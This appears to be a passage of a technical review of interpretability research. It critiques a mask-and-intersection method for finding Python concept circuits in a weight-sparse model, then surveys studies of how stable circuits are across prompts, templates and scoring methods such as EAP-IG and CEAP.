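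The model has eight layers, and each MLP block writes a vector of 2,048 numbers to the residual stream. According to OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, Gao and colleagues used this model to study how a model counts nested brackets and tracks variables. The rest of this section follows Wilam in calling each of the 2,048 output numbers a neuron, although the word usually refers to the units inside the block.

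### From a for loop to a mask

The 106 concepts consist of 43 constructs and 63 builtins. The constructs are types of node in Python's abstract syntax tree, the tree of statements and expressions into which Python parses a program. They include `For`, `If`, `Import` and `Break`. The builtins are functions, types and exceptions that every Python program can use without importing them, such as `print`, `list` and `ValueError`. Every prompt combines one construct with one builtin. A prompt for `For` and `list` might look like this:

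```python
def settle(trades):
    for price in list(trades):
        total = price
```

Wilam gets from such prompts to a circuit for the for loop as follows.

1. A program generates snippets that contain both a for loop and `list`. It takes variable names from five fields, such as finance and biology, and puts the code at the top level, inside a function or inside a class method. Sometimes it adds unrelated code before or after. It discards snippets that the model rates as very improbable and keeps 50.
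2. The model processes each snippet without generating any text. Wilam records the output of every layer's MLP block at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole snippet.
3. A neuron counts as active on a snippet if the absolute value of its output exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, which is 0.001, 0.1 or 0.5.
4. The neurons that are active on at least a share $C$ of the 50 snippets form the mask for this pair. $C$ is 20%, 50% or 80%.
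5. Wilam repeats these steps for loops that involve `dict`, `range` and other builtins. The neurons that appear in every one of these masks form the circuit for the for loop at that layer.

In symbols, the mask for construct $a$ and builtin $b$, and the circuit for construct $a$, are

$$M_{a,b} = \Big\{ j : \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbb{1}\{|z_j(x_i)| > \varepsilon\} \ge C \Big\}, \qquad A_a = \bigcap_{b} M_{a,b}$$

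where $z_j(x_i)$ is the output of neuron $j$ at the last token of snippet $x_i$. The circuit for a builtin is the intersection over constructs instead. The procedure is therefore a vote within each pair and a strict intersection between pairs. A few odd snippets can't remove a neuron, but a single builtin can.

The intersection removes only neurons whose activity varies between the prompts. A `return` statement normally appears inside a function definition, so a neuron that responds to function definitions would remain in every intersection for `Return`. The method also misses neurons that are active at the word `for` but not at the end of the snippet.

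The intersections cover fewer contexts than Wilam's description suggests. Wilam gives the full product of 43 constructs and 63 builtins as 1,276 pairs, but 43 × 63 is 2,709. The 63,800 prompts match 1,276 pairs with 50 prompts each, so the experiment covered 47% of the possible pairs. The Hugging Face card for the released data also gives 1,276 pairs, with no list of them or explanation of the gap. But the data files contain one mask per pair, named after its construct and builtin, so anyone who downloads them can recover the list.

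On average, the circuit for a construct is an intersection over about 30 builtins, and the circuit for a builtin is an intersection over about 20 constructs. The numbers can't be the same for every concept, because 1,276 is not a multiple of 43 or of 63. This makes the circuits harder to compare, since the circuit for a construct combined with few builtins may keep neurons that more contexts would have removed. Statements such as `pass` and `import` don't take a builtin as an argument, so they may have been combined with fewer builtins than `for` was. If so, part of any difference between their circuits comes from the number of contexts.

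### Checker prompts

Every for loop contains the token `for`, so the neurons that survive may respond to the word rather than the loop. Wilam tests this with checker prompts, which contain a concept's keyword but not the concept. The keyword appears in a string, in a comment, as part of a longer name (`breakdown_count` for `break`), as a dictionary key or in a printed message. Wilam checks that each prompt is valid Python, that the parsed program lacks the concept, and that the keyword is one of the prompt's tokens.

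Only 58 of the concepts have a suitable keyword, 24 of them constructs and 34 of them builtins. Each has about 50 checker prompts. From these, Wilam builds a second mask, $B$, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $C$, and splits the neurons into three groups: concept-only ($A \setminus B$, in the circuit but not in the checker mask), shared ($A \cap B$) and token-only ($B \setminus A$). The concept fraction is the share of the circuit that is concept-only:

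$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

The following table shows where some imaginary neurons would end up in the analysis of the for loop.

| What the neuron responds to | In $A$ | In $B$ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| For loops | yes | no | concept-only |
| Any indented block of code | yes | no | concept-only |
| The token `for` | yes | yes | shared |
| Any Python code at all | yes | yes | shared |
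| Strings and comments | no | yes | token-only |
| The builtin `list` | no | no | none |

The neuron for indented blocks is concept-only even though it isn't specific to loops. The checker prompts don't exclude it because they differ from the main prompts in other ways besides lacking a loop. Wilam's printed examples are all single lines, and several end by closing a string or a comment. A closer comparison would keep the snippet and replace the for loop with another construct that has a body, such as a while loop.

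A "concept-only" neuron can also be active on many of the checker prompts. At $C$ = 80%, a neuron that is active on 39 of 50 checker prompts just misses the mask $B$, so it counts as concept-only if it is in $A$.

### Concept fractions by layer and threshold

Wilam divides the 24 constructs with keywords into six "modular" ones, which are single statements such as `import` and `break`, and 18 others, such as `for` and `if`. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $C$ = 80%, the concept fractions by layer, in per cent, are:

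| Layer | Six modular constructs | 18 other constructs | 34 builtins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

In layer 1, nearly every neuron in the circuits is also in the checker masks. The share of concept-only neurons is largest in the middle and later layers, as one would expect if the model detects tokens first and computes the structure of the code afterwards.

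The mean fractions for all nine settings, with constructs before the slash and builtins after it, are:

| | $C$ = 20% | $C$ = 50% | $C$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 | 1.6% / 0.4% | 3.4% / 1.2% | 8.3% / 2.4% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 8.5% / 1.5% | 8.5% / 1.5% | 8.5% / 1.6% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | 9.9% / 0.5% | 9.9% / 0.5% | 9.8% / 0.3% |

Constructs exceed builtins in all nine settings, by a factor of about 3 to 30, which is good evidence that the difference doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. But the nine settings amount to only about five separate tests, because $C$ makes almost no difference once $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or more. Wilam writes that the ranking of individual constructs is stable across the settings, but gives no rank correlation.

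At the lowest threshold, raising $C$ from 20% to 80% multiplies the fraction for constructs by five. A higher $C$ makes it harder for a neuron to enter either mask. It probably removes more neurons from the checker masks than from the circuits, because the circuits' neurons have already passed an intersection. Some shared neurons would then be counted as concept-only. If so, many of the concept-only neurons at this setting are active on a fair number of checker prompts.

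The headline figure in *CSP-Atlas* is much higher than any of these averages. Concept-only neurons make up as much as 62.5% of the circuits when $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 leaves only the strongest activations. The figure comes from layer 5 at $C$ = 80%, where the totals for each group are:

| | Concept-only | Shared | Whole circuits | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six modular constructs | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
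| 18 other constructs | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 builtins | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0% |

The 62.5% comes from 10 of 16 neurons, totaled over six circuits. These circuits average fewer than three neurons each, out of a possible 2,048. If two of the ten concept-only neurons had also passed the threshold on the checker prompts, the fraction would be 50%. The mean over all constructs at the same setting is 9.8%, apparently because it includes all eight layers. The layer-5 result suggests that some strongly active neurons are associated with particular constructs, but there are too few of them for the percentage to mean much.

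Wilam acknowledges that the near-zero fractions for builtins are partly a product of the method. The circuit for `print` contains only the neurons common to its uses in loops, function definitions, assertions and other contexts. This excludes any neuron that represents what `print` is doing in one particular context, and the neurons most likely to remain are those that respond to the token itself. The low fractions are therefore weak evidence that the model has no concept of `print` beyond the word.

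The other 48 concepts have no checker prompts. They include 19 constructs without their own keyword, such as assignments and list comprehensions. Wilam places these 19 at the top of a four-tier ranking of concept signal, above the modular constructs, the other keyword constructs and the builtins, on the grounds that no keyword could explain their circuits. But they have no checker mask to subtract, so their position rests on an assumption rather than a measured fraction. Assignments are also so common that many snippets written for other constructs must contain them.

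### Six single-statement constructs

Wilam also grouped the concept-only sets of different concepts by Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index). The six constructs that Wilam calls modular, `Import`, `ImportFrom`, `Break`, `Continue`, `Pass` and `Assert`, ended up together. They have little in common in meaning, but each is a single statement with no nested body. Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by their computational structure more than by their meaning.

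The grouping is clearest at layer 3, where the six make up one of the four clusters Wilam gets by cutting the tree of concepts. At later layers, including layer 5, they are still closer to one another than to other concepts but are split across two or more of the four clusters. Wilam's description also fits `return`, which is a single statement without a body, but Wilam classes it as non-modular because non-modular constructs may need a body, a target or some surrounding structure. By that standard, `break` and `continue` fit poorly in the modular group, since they need a loop around them.

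Measuring activations at the last token may also explain the cluster. A statement such as `pass` or `break` is short, so at the end of a snippet the last token is the keyword or close to it. In a for loop, the body comes between the keyword and the last token. The six constructs may therefore share neurons that respond to a keyword statement that has just ended, whatever it does. Such neurons would also raise the concept fractions of the six, because the keyword in a checker prompt is not a statement. Recording activations at a fixed distance after each statement would help separate this effect from a real category of single-statement constructs.

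### Neurons that are always active

None of the 106 circuits is empty at any of the nine settings. Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated circuitry for every concept, because random masks with the same number of active neurons would share almost no neurons.

The arithmetic supports Wilam. If each of the 2,048 neurons had a 90% chance of being active in each of 63 contexts, independently of the others, the expected number in the intersection would be

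$$2{,}048 \times 0.9^{63} \approx 2.7$$

With the actual average of about 30 contexts, random masks would have 87 neurons in common. But the masks in this model are probably much sparser. If AbsTopK keeps a quarter of the values, at most 512 neurons are active on each snippet, or 25,600 activations over 50 snippets. A neuron must be active on at least 40 snippets to pass at $C$ = 80%, so a mask can have at most 640 neurons, or 31%. Random masks of that density would have less than one neuron in common after seven contexts.

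Rejecting this hypothesis proves very little, because the hypothesis assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be active, which nobody would expect of a trained network. A neuron that is active on every prompt remains in every intersection and belongs to all 106 circuits, but its presence in a mask gives no information about any concept. If its output always exceeds 0.5, one such neuron is enough to make every circuit non-empty at every setting.

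Weight-sparse models seem to have parts like this. In the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues analysed, one of the channels that determine where a head attends was close to constant. Fixing it at a constant value on all text raised the model's loss by only about a sixth as much as setting it to zero. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and found parts that were active on much of the text with no visible pattern, even though removing them did a lot of damage. Drori suspects they work much like a constant bias.

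The counts at layer 5 fit the same explanation. One always-active neuron per circuit would contribute 6 shared neurons to the modular constructs, 18 to the other constructs and 34 to the builtins. The actual counts are 6, 23 and 36. If none of the 34 builtin circuits is empty at this layer, at least 32 of them consist of exactly one neuron, which is also active on the checker prompts. It could be the same neuron in each circuit, but 32 different neurons, each responding to the name of its own builtin, would produce the same totals.

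The released masks could settle this, because they record which of the 2,048 neurons each circuit contains. Intersecting all 106 circuits at layer 5 would show whether one neuron appears in all of them. A more general control would repeatedly intersect about 30 pair masks drawn at random from many different constructs and builtins. Unlike Wilam's comparison with random masks, this control preserves how often each neuron is active. A neuron that usually remains in these mixed intersections is not evidence of a circuit for the for loop, even if it also remains after intersecting all the contexts that contain a for loop.

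The checker prompts partly address this problem, because an always-active neuron is active on them too, so it counts as shared and lowers the concept fraction. Removing one such neuron from each modular circuit at layer 5 would raise the fraction from 10 out of 16 to 10 out of 10. The objection therefore undermines the argument from non-empty circuits and leaves the circuits without checker prompts in doubt, but it doesn't account for the concept-only neurons.

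The 42 concept-only entries for constructs must come from neurons that are active with some constructs and not with others. Neurons that are active on every full snippet but inactive on the short checker prompts would also be concept-only, whatever the construct. But they would be concept-only for the builtins too, because the circuits for builtins come from the same snippets, and the builtins have no concept-only neurons at layer 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5.

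That still doesn't make the neurons specific to one construct. A neuron that responds to any indented block could appear in the circuits for `for`, `while` and `if`. The totals add up neurons across circuits, so they may count the same neuron several times.

### Masks compared with ablation and patching

A mask shows that a neuron's output reliably exceeds a threshold at the end of snippets that contain a construct. When checker prompts are used, it also shows that this happens less reliably when only the keyword is present. It doesn't show whether anything later in the model uses the neuron's output. Wilam did no ablations in *CSP-Atlas* and acknowledges that some concept-only neurons may have no effect on how the model processes the construct.

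Masks also discard the sign and size of an activation, and the models of Gao and colleagues use both. In the string-closing circuit, one channel is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. Wilam's threshold applies to the absolute value, so a neuron like this would count as active in both cases, and the mask would not distinguish them. In the model that Wilam studied, another channel represents how deeply lists are nested by the size of its activation. A mask would be the same for one level of nesting as for two if both activations exceeded $\varepsilon$. (Wilam's masks omit this channel's activation because it comes from attention and they cover only MLP outputs.) The value of an always-active neuron may therefore carry information about a concept, even though its presence in the mask does not.

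Patching misses whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, even if the model needs it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable has the same name in both prompts of a pair, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model uses that part to find the right variable. Intersection has nearly the opposite problem, because it keeps whatever is the same in every context, whether or not the model needs it.

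The two kinds of circuit also need different tests. A circuit found by patching is meant to reproduce a behaviour, so a researcher can measure its faithfulness by ablating everything else. Wilam's method doesn't use the model's output, so its circuits have no behaviour to reproduce. Gao and colleagues connect their circuits to outputs by pruning. For each task, they search for the smallest set of parts that still performs well when every other part is fixed at its average activation. They then ablate only the circuit in the full model and confirm that performance collapses.

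One could test a concept circuit by ablating the concept-only neurons and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting code with the construct but not at predicting the checker prompts. Ablating the same number of random neurons would provide a baseline, as in *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026), a later study of dense models. In a weight-sparse model, it would also be practical to list the few components that read from each concept-only neuron, since most possible connections are zero.

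Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give an example of such a test for single weights. They ablate one weight and have a language model describe the places in the text where the model's predictions changed. They then restore the weight only at the places that fit the description. If the description is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

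A description that is true at every position in the text would pass this test perfectly but explain nothing, just as a neuron that is always active remains in every intersection. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any description that holds at more than half of the positions. With this rule, and with fresh text for the final check, they explained 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in a code model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A similar limit on how often a neuron may be active in ordinary code would be easy to add to Wilam's method.

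Ablation can also mislead. Drori pruned a sparse model on a nonsense task: following sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". A circuit of about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she", got this right more than 95% of the time. The model had presumably never learned this rule, so pruning assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else. Drori also found a part that identified questions in the pruned model but not in the original one. Wilam's masks avoid this problem because they describe the activations of the intact model.

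## How much circuits change when the prompts change

When two sets of prompts give different circuits for the same task, what the difference means depends on how the prompts changed. Researchers have studied three kinds of change:

| Change | What stays the same | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same distribution | The task and the mix of templates | Coefficient of variation of edge scores; Jaccard index between circuits |
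| New wording | The content and the right answer | Jaccard index between circuits |
| New template or word order | The task, as a person would describe it | Jaccard index between per-prompt circuits; clustering of those circuits |

If circuits differ after the first change, the likely cause is sampling noise, because both sets of prompts contain the same kinds of sentence in the same proportions. A difference after the third change may mean that the model actually handles the prompts differently. Another measure, rank correlation, compares the edge scores directly, without first choosing which edges belong to the circuit.

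### New prompts from the same distribution

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured how much the scores of single edges in GPT-2 small vary between prompts. They computed each edge's exact indirect effect on every prompt for IOI and for the greater-than task, which consists of the war prompts that Haklay and colleagues also used. An edge's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its scores over the prompts divided by the absolute value of their mean, was often about 0.5. It was often above 1 when they used EAP estimates instead of the exact effects, so much of the variation in EAP scores comes from the estimate rather than the model.

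These figures describe single prompts. Averaging over prompts reduces the variation, because the standard error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. If an edge has a true mean score of 0.32 and a coefficient of variation of 1, and the threshold is 0.3, its average falls below the threshold about 27% of the time with 100 prompts and about 2% of the time with 1,000. An edge with a true mean of 0.6 almost never drops out, even with 100 prompts. High variation between prompts therefore makes it uncertain whether edges near the threshold are included, but has little effect on the strongest edges.

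To see how whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of the data and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The third task, subject-verb agreement (SVA), requires the model to choose a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. Its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. The mean Jaccard indices were:

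| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
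| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling. Only GPT-2 small on SVA reaches this threshold, with resampling producing the same circuit every time. Without that row, the bootstrap mean is 0.50. The paraphrase mean covers only the first five rows, over which the mean is 0.43 for bootstrap resampling and 0.75 for new datasets.

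Bootstrapping changes the circuits more than new datasets do. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. This is odd because bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands shifts in the prompts better than sampling noise. A more likely explanation is that the datasets differed in some other way, such as size.

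Some of the circuits were also tiny. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the EAP-IG circuits that Méloux and colleagues found with various settings had between 6 and 12 edges, out of several hundred thousand in the model. At this size, two circuits that share five of their seven edges have a Jaccard index of only 0.56. The low figures for the Llama models on IOI therefore come from very small circuits that mostly fail to reproduce the model's answers, and a larger, more faithful circuit might be more stable.

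The edges that vary between circuits also come from a small subset of the model's edges. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits by varying the data and several settings of the method together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them.

### Weighting each step by how far the activation moves

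Better scores can remove some of this instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to the way EAP-IG averages slopes. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ equal steps, let $a^k$ be one coordinate of the writer's output after $k$ steps, and $g^k$ the slope of the metric with respect to that coordinate. EAP-IG gives the coordinate a score of

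$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

while their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), gives it

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

The edge's score is the sum over all coordinates. (Both formulas measure the change from corrupted to clean, which reverses the sign used earlier but doesn't affect a ranking by absolute score.) EAP-IG moves the input in equal steps and gives every slope the same weight, but the activation usually moves farther in some steps than in others. CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves in that step.

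An example from Wu and colleagues shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two branches of a network add separately to the output, and the input moves in three steps:

| | Movement in each step | Slope in each step | EAP-IG | CEAP | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 10/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Branch 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Branch 1 does most of its moving in the second step, when its activation has no effect on the output. EAP-IG counts that step no more than the others and ranks branch 1 first, although branch 2 has the larger effect. (The paper prints the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3, which is three times too large but leaves the order unchanged.)

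Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the branches simply add up, as in this example. The proof doesn't cover the interactions in a real transformer or show that the scores are stable. Wu and colleagues tested stability on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits separately for each template. The CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits.

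CEAP was not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues found sufficient for EAP-IG, so the size of the advantage at five steps is unclear.

### How many prompts a stable circuit needs

Using more prompts would solve the problem if sampling noise were the only cause, but evidence from image models suggests that a hundred or so examples are not enough. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each of their circuits accounts for how the model recognizes one class of object, such as zebras. To make the corrupted input, they cut the object out of the image and filled the gap with plausible background.

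Each circuit came from 128 images. Circuits for the same class from different samples overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8, more than circuits for different classes did. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. They say several overlapping sets of edges can perform the same function, so the method should be seen as producing a distribution over circuits.

Redundancy and noise can together make circuits differ between samples. Suppose either of two edges is enough to recognise a zebra. ACDC can delete the first one it tests, because the other is sufficient, but it must then keep the other. With fixed data and a fixed testing order, the result would be the same every time. With a new sample, a small change in the scores can push the first edge above the threshold and keep it in the circuit. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 images per circuit would help separate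 the two explanations, since noise in the scores shrinks as the sample grows.

Another response is to require stability from the start. Żukowska and colleagues point to certified circuits, a method for neurons in vision models. It guarantees that a decision to include a part in a circuit or exclude it would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

How much stability matters also depends on what the circuit is for. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits of sparse features to steer a model away from behaviours such as toxic language. It averages the directions of the selected features at each layer and adds the result to the residual stream. Drawing a new set of example prompts changed neither these averaged directions nor the effect on behaviour. An average of many features can be stable even if a few of them change.

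### New wording and new templates

In Méloux and colleagues' results, circuits from paraphrased prompts are about as stable as circuits from new datasets. But Wu and colleagues consider rephrasing the most serious source of variation because they found no remedy for it.

Both can be right if each paraphrased dataset contains a mix of wordings. Edge a in the earlier four-edge example matters on only half of the prompts, but its average will be close to 0.45 in any large dataset with the same mix, so it will look stable. One has to score each prompt separately to detect the variation between prompts.

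Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompts. The prompts came from 15 sentence frames, each with a singular and a plural version. At the circuit size used, faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Noise in the single-prompt scores can't explain the lack of overlap between groups, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

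The position of the noun may explain part of the difference. In "The teachers the parents", the verb must agree with the last word, so the model already has the noun's number at the token where it makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to carry the number from the second word to the end. The model therefore needs different routes through the network for the two prompts, even though the same grammatical rule applies to both. The corrupted prompts also change different positions, the last word in one case and words near the start in the other.

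Circuits also varied with the template on the IOI task, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, did not reach the faithfulness target.

### Tracing one prompt without patching

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a very different method, ACC++. ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so the differences it finds can't come from the choice of one.

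ACC++ explains why attention heads attend where they do. When a head at token $d$ considers an earlier token $s$, it computes a score from the two residual streams, $x_d$ and $x_s$, and a fixed matrix. A standard factorisation (singular value decomposition) splits this matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$:

$$\text{score}(d, s) = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

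The head then converts its scores for all tokens into attention weights that sum to 1. Since $x_d$ is the sum of the outputs $o_i$ of earlier components, each component contributes $(o_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$ to the score through direction $k$. Franco and colleagues call a component's output along one such direction a signal.

1. Run the model once on the prompt and find the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
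2. For each attention head among them, list all the signals that contribute to its attention from $d$ to $s$.
3. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight. Subtract them one by one, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Do the same for signals written at token $s$, then repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the signals, until no heads are left to trace.

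The subtraction in step 3 only requires recalculating one head's attention weights from stored values, so the model doesn't have to run again. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 154 edges on average.

ACC++ guarantees that the signals affect where a head attends, but not that they affect the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested the latter separately by ablating signals, and often found a measurable effect on the model's IOI performance. ACC++ can identify a signal that an MLP block wrote, but not what caused the block to write it.

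### Clusters of IOI prompts

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with two orders of names and 15 wordings. The recipient is named first in ABBA prompts ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and second in BABA prompts ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). They computed the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits, counting edges as the same only if they used the same singular direction. They grouped the circuits by average-linkage clustering, which starts with each circuit on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance.

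In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, and smaller ones, based on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". The two models are similar in size, so scale doesn't explain the difference.

For each cluster, Franco and colleagues chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others as its representative. The two representatives for GPT-2 small shared many signals. The clearest difference was at head 9.9, a name mover head, which received very different signals in the two orders.

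A language model interpreted each signal by writing a short description based on text where the signal was strong. In the BABA circuit, four heads marked the recipient's name as the "second item in a parallel pair", and another head wrote a matching signal at the last token, which led head 9.9 to attend to that name. This method can't work in ABBA prompts, where the second name is the wrong answer. There, head 9.9 relied on vaguer signals, such as one for parallel structures that repeat an earlier element.

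This may explain why GPT-2 is sensitive to name order, since one order allows a shortcut that the other doesn't. But this explanation depends on the machine-written descriptions of the signals. Only 63% of the IOI signals in GPT-2 small had a description that a second language model matched to the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than to random text. The figure was 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia, the clusters show that the signals depend on the wording, but clustering alone doesn't explain why.

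Franco and colleagues used the same approach to compare languages. They translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. Largely the same components took part in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. Some of the signals that distinguish ABBA from BABA therefore seem to be common to all four languages, while others are specific to one language even when the same heads carry them.

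The distance between two languages' circuits also correlated with standard measures of how far apart the languages are, at 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of those include English, the only non-Romance language, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between English and the others.

### Sparse models across templates

Training might reduce the dependence on templates. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models, and one possible reason is that a model with few connections has to use the same circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on the coding models from that work, with two tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and predicting what follows `else` or `elif`. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The mean Jaccard indices between prompts with different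 templates were:

| Model | Quotation marks | `else` and `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Dense, smaller | 0.375 | 0.416 |
| Dense, larger | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Among the sparse models, circuits for different templates overlap more as the number of nonzero weights falls. Circuits for the two tasks also overlap more, by an amount comparable to the increase between templates on the quotation task. If sparsity made the model merge its circuits for one task, that would not obviously explain the increase between tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sparser models may instead be using more of the same parts for unrelated purposes.

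A simpler explanation may be that fewer nonzero weights leave the circuits fewer edges that can carry much information. Circuits that stay the same size will then overlap more, whatever the model is computing.

The results for the dense models further weaken the case for sparsity. Both dense models have more overlap between templates than any sparse model on quotation marks, while only the sparsest model has more overlap than both of them on `else` and `elif`. Making activations sparse as well as weights reduced the overlap. In the model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, it fell from 0.312 to 0.257 on quotation marks when only half of the activations could be nonzero.

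The circuits for different templates still overlap more than chance would produce. Two random sets, each with 5.2% of the edges, would have an index of about 0.03, and the lowest figure in the table is about ten times that.

### Soft circuits and generalisation

All these comparisons of edge sets depend on the threshold for including an edge. Suppose three edges score 0.9, 0.31 and 0.1 on one set of prompts and 0.9, 0.29 and 0.1 on another. With a threshold of 0.3, the first circuit has two edges and the second has one, so the Jaccard index is 0.5 although the scores are almost identical.

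Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off with a soft circuit, which gives every edge a weight instead of including or excluding it. For a subtask $s$, such as adding two three-digit numbers, the weight $c_s(e)$ of edge $e$ is its indirect effect on the model's performance, averaged over the subtask's prompts. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by weight in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the example above it is 1. The stability of the model's circuit is the average correlation between two subtasks drawn at random:

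$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big]$$

If there are several ways to divide the task into subtasks, Sun takes the lowest result.

Rank correlation has its own weakness because it weights every edge equally. Most of the roughly 79,000 edges that Sun counts in Gemma-2-2B probably have little effect on any one task, and random changes in their order can lower the correlation even if the important edges stay at the top.

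Sun argues that a model that has learned a general method should use it for every subtask. If it has a separate method for each length of number, it will eventually be given a length it has no method for. To test this, Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, including one where the first number was longer and another where the second was. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 put all 64 in a single family, so the subtasks do have something in common.

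The order of the numbers does not affect their sum, so a model that had fully learned addition would not need separate families. Gemma-2-2B was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The split between the families is therefore consistent with a failure to generalise.

Stability is only desirable when the subtasks require the same method. Sun showed this with Boolean expressions in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In expressions that contain only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model used a different soft circuit when they were present, and its accuracy dropped by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should respond to them. The soft circuits differed here too, but accuracy dropped much less.

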